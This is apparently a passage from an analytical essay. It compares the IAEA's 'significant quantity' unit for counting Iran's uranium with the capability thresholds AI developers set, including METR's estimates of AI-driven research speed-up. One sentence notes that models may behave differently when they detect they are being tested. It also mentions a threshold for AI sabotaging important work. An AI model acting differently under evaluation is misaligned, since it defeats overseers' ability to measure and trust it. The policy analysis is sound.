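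Lincy and Milhollin wrote that Iran's stock in May 2025 could fuel "up to eight" warheads. They assumed that each weapon needs 20 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent, which they equated with 33.6 kg of Iran's 60 percent material. On that assumption, eight weapons would take only 269 kg, and Iran's 408.6 kg would be enough for twelve. The figure of eight may come from an earlier edition, when the stock was smaller.

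The table shows how the count changes with the SQ. Sokolski proposed an SQ below 12.5 kg, and NRDC's value is 3 kg. The October 2024 figure is from the IAEA report that B1TV described.

| Uranium-235 per bomb | 60 percent uranium per bomb | October 2024 (182.3 kg) | June 2025 (440.9 kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 kg | 41.7 kg | 4.4 | 10.6 |
| 12.5 kg | 20.8 kg | 8.8 | 21.2 |
| 3 kg | 5 kg | 36.5 | 88.2 |

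The count of 88 is not a serious estimate of Iran's potential arsenal, because NRDC's 3 kg figure assumes a skilled builder and a weak explosion. A count of 21 is easier to believe, but the public evidence for lower uranium figures is thin. A diplomat said in 2023 that one bomb would take more than 55 kg of this uranium, which would put the count at eight at most.

Under any of these figures for the material needed per bomb, Iran had enough for more than one bomb in October 2024, and its stock had grown to 2.4 times that size by June 2025. A government deciding whether to worry would reach the same answer if the count were eight bombs or 21.

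The size of the SQ matters much more when the amount of material is small. The 8 kg that inspectors had not verified is a fifth of the current SQ, but would be more than one and a half bombs' worth if the SQ were 3 kg. If a future agreement removed 95 percent of the stock, the remaining 22 kg would be about half an SQ at 25 kg, one bomb's worth at 12.5 kg and more than four at 3 kg. Whether the agreement was judged to have left Iran without enough material for a bomb would depend on the SQ used.

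Eric Brewer of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, worries that such a remainder could arise because Iran might say 100 kg of the uranium had blown up in the strikes, and nobody would ever know whether this was true (Winkie, 2026, *Iran's nuclear stockpile*, CNN). That much of the uranium is 2.4 SQs, or nearly five if an SQ were 12.5 kg of U-235.

### Uranium below 60 percent

Press counts usually leave out the rest of Iran's enriched uranium. In June 2025 Iran also had 6,024.4 kg enriched up to 5 percent, which is about 4 SQs, since one SQ of low-enriched uranium contains 75 kg of uranium-235. Another 184.1 kg was enriched up to 20 percent, the boundary between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. That is about 1.5 SQs if counted as highly enriched uranium, but only about half an SQ if its enrichment is slightly below 20 percent.

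In 2015 the White House also said that Iran had enough raw material for about 10 nuclear weapons. That stock was almost entirely low-enriched. A 98 percent cut left 300 kg of gas, which implies about 15 tonnes beforehand, or roughly 5 SQs by the IAEA's table. The White House must therefore have counted the weapon-grade uranium that Iran could eventually extract from the stock. Iran's material was counted as about ten bombs in both 2015 and 2025, but Iran would have needed two or three months to produce the material for its first bomb in 2015 and only days or weeks by 2025.

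### Knowledge, facilities and intention

Grossi has tried to correct the impression that the count refers to existing weapons. He told the Associated Press in October 2025 that Iran's material could in theory make around 10 weapons, "but that doesn't mean that Iran has them". CNN's article attributed the figure of ten to international inspectors without that caveat.

A state also needs working plants to make a bomb. Brewer told CNN that Iran could enrich its stock to 90 percent in days to weeks if it had an operating enrichment plant. It would then have to turn the gas into metal, and it is unclear whether Iran can still do this after the 2025 strikes. China, which had its plants ready, took three to five weeks in 1964 to convert its enriched uranium and assemble a bomb, according to physicist Hui Zhang. Grossi said in October 2026 that nothing indicated Iran had tried to repair or rebuild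 its damaged plants, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. The number of SQs does not reflect the condition of the plants, so it was 10.6 both before and after the bombing, provided that the uranium survived.

The count also does not measure intention. In May 2025 Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent amounted to 9.8 SQs. That same month the U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Iran was almost certainly not producing nuclear weapons, though it had put itself in a better position to do so. Both can be true because the SQ figure measures how much uranium Iran had, not what the government was doing with it.

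By late 2026 even the amount of uranium was uncertain. The IAEA said in its June report that it could not give the current size, composition or whereabouts of the stock. In satellite images from early in the year, it had seen regular traffic around the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored the 60 percent uranium. Grossi described a "widespread impression" that the stock was still near Isfahan, according to The Straits Times' *‘Very strong’ nuclear verification needed in Iran after war*.

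A memorandum of 17 June 2026 briefly offered a way to find out. Iran and the United States planned to decide what to do with the stock, and one option was to dilute it under IAEA supervision. President Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July, according to the IAEA's November report, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reported that the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years.

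In the November report, Grossi wrote that the agency could not rule out diversion of declared material, though it had not found that Iran diverted any. Inspectors could not locate the 440.9 kg or another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency also wanted to see an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it had never inspected and could not precisely locate. On 18 November Grossi told the Board that gradual, technical steps could allow inspectors to return, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

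People who say that Iran "has" uranium for ten bombs are therefore repeating an estimate from June 2025.

### The case for keeping the convention

Even so, there are good reasons to keep counting in the existing SQs. Iran's negotiators, the American envoy and the head of the IAEA all put Iran's stock at ten or eleven bombs' worth. So did Moshe Edri, the head of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, who called it equivalent to "more than 10 nuclear devices", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran has several tons of nuclear material outside IAEA's scope*. Governments at war rarely agree on such a measure, and a common one lets them argue about where the uranium is without first agreeing on how much material a bomb needs, which the states that know best keep secret.

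The unit has also stayed at 25 kg, so a rise from 4.4 to 10.6 SQs can only mean that Iran enriched more uranium. If the IAEA had switched to 12.5 kg between those two reports, the count would have risen from 4.4 to 21.2, and more than 60 percent of the increase would have come from the new definition. That could be dangerous, because military action against Iran had followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months, according to the Business Times.

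However, any fixed number would make counts comparable over time, and the only advantage of 25 kg is that everyone already uses it. Keeping it fixed also means that if a capable state needs less, the count will understate the number of bombs year after year. Reporters could avoid both problems by giving the kilograms and enrichment level first, as the IAEA's Iran reports do, and adding SQs only as a rough guide to scale.

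## What the case shows about setting AI capability thresholds

Companies that build advanced AI have a problem like SAGSI's in the 1970s. They have promised to guard against models with dangerous abilities, so they must decide which abilities are dangerous enough to require safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first set of such thresholds in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and legislators in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them.

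A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Once a model reaches the threshold, the developer is supposed to add safeguards, for example filters that block dangerous requests or stronger protection against theft of the model.

### The thresholds in late 2026

OpenAI defines two levels of AI capability. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while a "Critical" model could open new ones, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a Critical model needs safeguards while it is still in development.

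Google calls its equivalents "critical capability levels" and assessed its newest large model against them in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one concerns the automation of research.

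In August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on Google's safety documents, points out that Google could not rule out reaching several of its own thresholds either. The IAEA defines the SQ in nearly the same words. But the agency made that judgement for plutonium only once, when it adopted 8 kg, and inspectors have only had to measure the material since. AI developers have to make the judgement again for every new model.

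### Whose abilities the threshold assumes

The SQ assumes a government building its first bomb. Anthropic names two kinds of weapon-maker. The first is a person or group with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, whom a model might help make a known type of weapon. The second is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, for whom a model might replace one of the few hundred specialists able to develop a new type.

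Assuming a novice bomb-maker made the SQ more lenient, because a beginner wastes plutonium, whereas assuming a novice user presumably makes an AI threshold stricter, because a model can explain known methods before it can do the work of a world-leading expert.

Anthropic has also changed its choice. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state weapons programme of moderate means. The closest equivalent in the current policy refers to the well-resourced team, and Anthropic revised it in May 2026 to match the threat more closely. Neither change resulted from a discovery about how many experts it takes to build a weapon.

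Anthropic's current policy improves on the IAEA's definition by comparing the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed comparison, each model might seem to add little to what its predecessor could do, even if the total help became very large. The IAEA never wrote down a loss rate or a level of skill for its reference bomb-maker, so nobody can tell how that bomb-maker should change as technology spreads.

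According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for speeding up AI research if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. This standard is easy to picture but hard to measure, because good engineers differ a great deal.

### Telling 1.97 from 2

Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closest to being numerical. The company would cross it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company would also cross it if AI capabilities improved at twice the normal pace, provided automation plausibly explained much of the increase and the trend seemed likely to accelerate further.

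Twice the pace means two years of normal progress in one. If capability inputs grow $g$-fold in a normal year, then a year at $s$ times the normal pace gives growth of

$$G = g^{s}$$

In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, so $g$ is 9. At twice the pace, growth is 81-fold, rather than the 18-fold that doubling 9 would give.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that the evidence pointed to a speed-up of less than 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted report and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. In the example above, a speed-up of 1.97 gives 76-fold growth, compared with 81-fold for a speed-up of 2. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations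 leaned towards thinking it had not.

In November METR published the results of 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The threshold of 2 is well inside that interval. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it, in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

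The IAEA's formula for the smallest detectable loss can also be used to estimate roughly the smallest speed-up that METR's method can detect. A 95 percent interval spans about 3.92 standard errors, so METR's standard error is around 0.33. Multiplying by 3.29 gives 1.1, so the method could reliably distinguish no speed-up (a factor of 1) from a speed-up of about 2.1, though this is only approximate because the interval is lopsided. Anthropic's threshold is therefore near the limit of what METR can detect. The threshold and the measurement are much better matched than at Rokkasho, where accounting for a year's production could detect only a loss of several SQs.

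But Anthropic has to answer a harder question than IAEA inspectors, who don't have to decide whether 7.9 or 8.1 kg is missing because either amount would justify an investigation. Anthropic has to say whether its progress is above or below 2, and no realistic improvement in benchmarks would distinguish 1.97 from 2.

On 10 November Anthropic told investors, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner thinks allowing for expectations makes sense, because benchmark scores appear after the research that produced them. But outsiders cannot check the forecasts, which were among the material that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing.

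### No kilogram for capability

Any competent laboratory can measure a mass of plutonium, even if a large plant cannot measure all of its plutonium well enough, but AI capability has no agreed unit. Developers rely on collections of tests, which become too easy as models improve. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, meaning they no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones.

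The same happened in biology. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. Passing them does not show that the risk is high either. The company supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

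A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, a problem inspectors do not face when they weigh plutonium. Google's safety report has a section on this, and Mowshowitz found that Google's new model recognised tests much more often than earlier ones.

OpenAI has proposed a common measure. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it wants developers to use perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model has reached a shared threshold. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

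$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th piece of a text with $n$ pieces. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely continuations.

Perplexity could partly serve as a common measure for AI models, as the kilogram does for plutonium, if all developers tested on the same text. It would not show whether a model could help someone build a weapon, because it measures general ability. The threshold would have to be set by convention, and OpenAI has left open where it would be.

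### Who pays and who decides

IAEA member states resisted a smaller SQ partly because they would have had to pay for the extra inspections. In AI, the company that pays for the safeguards also sets the threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders oversees the framework.

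Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety policy is the clearest example of practical burdens shaping a revision. The company had previously pledged not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. It dropped the pledge because the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI had announced in 2025 that it might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system.

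Anthropic left the thresholds in place, kept the demanding safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and made more modest plans for itself. It had considered defining the future safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, but decided that this would defeat their purpose. The IAEA had similarly kept the SQ at one bomb's worth while allowing larger inspection goals at plants that could not meet it.

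People disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken its word. Holden Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), pointed out that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that people had still relied on the promises, and that breaking them made future cooperation harder. GovAI judged that it was better for the company to admit its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow.

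GovAI's argument is persuasive, but the change also reduced the consequences of crossing a threshold. In November 2026 Anthropic met the threshold for automated research and said it was evaluating the implications. The policy now requires outside review of any heavily redacted risk report covering such models and sets out company plans for security and monitoring, but it does not require a halt. That may have made it easier for Anthropic to admit crossing the threshold. The IAEA had the opposite incentive, because a lower SQ would have exposed plants that could not meet it.

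Outside reviewers can correct some of a developer's bias. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The IAEA's 8 kg figure never had a comparable public review by an outside body with access to the confidential reasoning behind it.

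### When the line becomes a danger sign

Progress at 2 times the old pace is little different from progress at 1.9 times, just as 8 kg of plutonium is little different from 7.9 kg. Yet the Financial Times reported that the threshold had been crossed under the headline "Anthropic's AI advances trigger new safety fears on eve of IPO", according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, described METR's findings on the speed-up as possibly the scariest AI report she had ever seen.

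These reactions are more defensible than the habit of using SQs to count bombs. The IAEA chose the SQ only to plan inspections, whereas AI developers mean their thresholds to mark danger. OpenAI, for example, defines its levels by the severity of the possible harm. Nobody seems to have used AI thresholds in a way that resembles dividing a uranium stock by 25 kg, probably because there is no stock to divide. A more likely mistake is to treat a model just below a threshold as safe.

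### Rewritten within months

The IAEA has kept its 8 and 25 kg figures through every reform since 1977. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, and at least six of those revisions affected the thresholds. The table lists the main changes at Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Date | Developer | What changed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | A model's ability to copy itself and survive independently leads to more testing, no longer automatically to stricter safeguards; new threshold for AI research | The original level did not justify the stricter safeguards; AI research could outpace risk assessment |
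| March 2025 | Anthropic | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two | To clarify which abilities need stronger safeguards |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Two levels, High and Critical; persuasion moved out of the framework | To tie each level to specific commitments |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Company plans separated from industry recommendations | Ambiguous thresholds, competition, cost |
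| April 2026 | Anthropic | Automated research threshold redefined | To reflect the original intent better |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Threshold for new biological and chemical weapons redefined | To match the threat better |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Automated research threshold redefined again | Doubts about what would count as crossing it |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Further rewrite announced | To cover more capable models and the settings they work in |

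Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that, at the time of the framework's latest rewrite, OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023. OpenAI promises a framework that covers training as well as release in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

Many of these reasons are good. In 2023 language models were essentially chat programs, and a threshold written for them could easily miss the risks of models that use computers and run code on their own. It would make no sense for an AI company to keep its first thresholds for half a century.

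Some of the changes still made the policy looser. In October 2024 Anthropic doubled the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced its staff to put frequent testing ahead of good testing. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety margin between current models and the next threshold, saying the science could not support a precise figure. The IAEA relaxed its detection goal for plutonium from two or three weeks to a month for similarly practical reasons.

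The July 2026 change shows why drift is hard to judge from outside. Anthropic specified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if AI tools made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been. Its reason, that it wants to detect the start of a runaway acceleration, is coherent. But the company narrowed the definition in the same month that, by METR's estimate, it may have reached 2.

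Frequent revision also makes findings hard to compare over time. When Iran's stock rose from 4.4 to 10.6 SQs, the SQ had not changed, so the cause could only be more uranium. Anthropic changed its definition of automated research twice between its risk report of February 2026 and its announcement in November, so a reader cannot tell from the two results alone how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the wording. Developers could largely solve this by publishing each result under both the old and the new definition for a while.

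### What comparisons with the IAEA have said

People who compare IAEA safeguards with AI governance seem to have written little about how the SQ was chosen. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* deals with another part of the agency's method, the trade-off between the chance of detection and the number of measurements. Moritz von Knebel's undated *Case Study* defines the SQ and draws thirteen lessons for AI standards, but none concerns the choice of 8 or 25 kg.

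The first lesson is that oversight can improve considerably over time and that "lock-in effects are minimal". This fairly describes the agreements and inspection methods, which changed a great deal after Iraq, but not the SQ. A regulator who applied the lesson to every part of a safeguards system might adopt a provisional number too casually, as the IAEA arguably did.

Von Knebel's warning about benchmarks is stronger. Before 1991 the IAEA judged its work by how fully inspectors met their goals, and Iraq scored 100 percent while running a secret weapons programme. A smaller SQ would not have led inspectors to sites they did not know about. An AI developer could repeat the IAEA's mistake by testing its released models thoroughly but the stronger ones it uses internally less carefully. METR's estimate of 1.9 depended on data from such unreleased models.

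Von Knebel also suggests a "significant quantity" of computing power, still to be determined, below which small developers would be exempt. Unlike capability, computing power can be counted. But as algorithms improve, the same amount produces a more capable model, so regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold.
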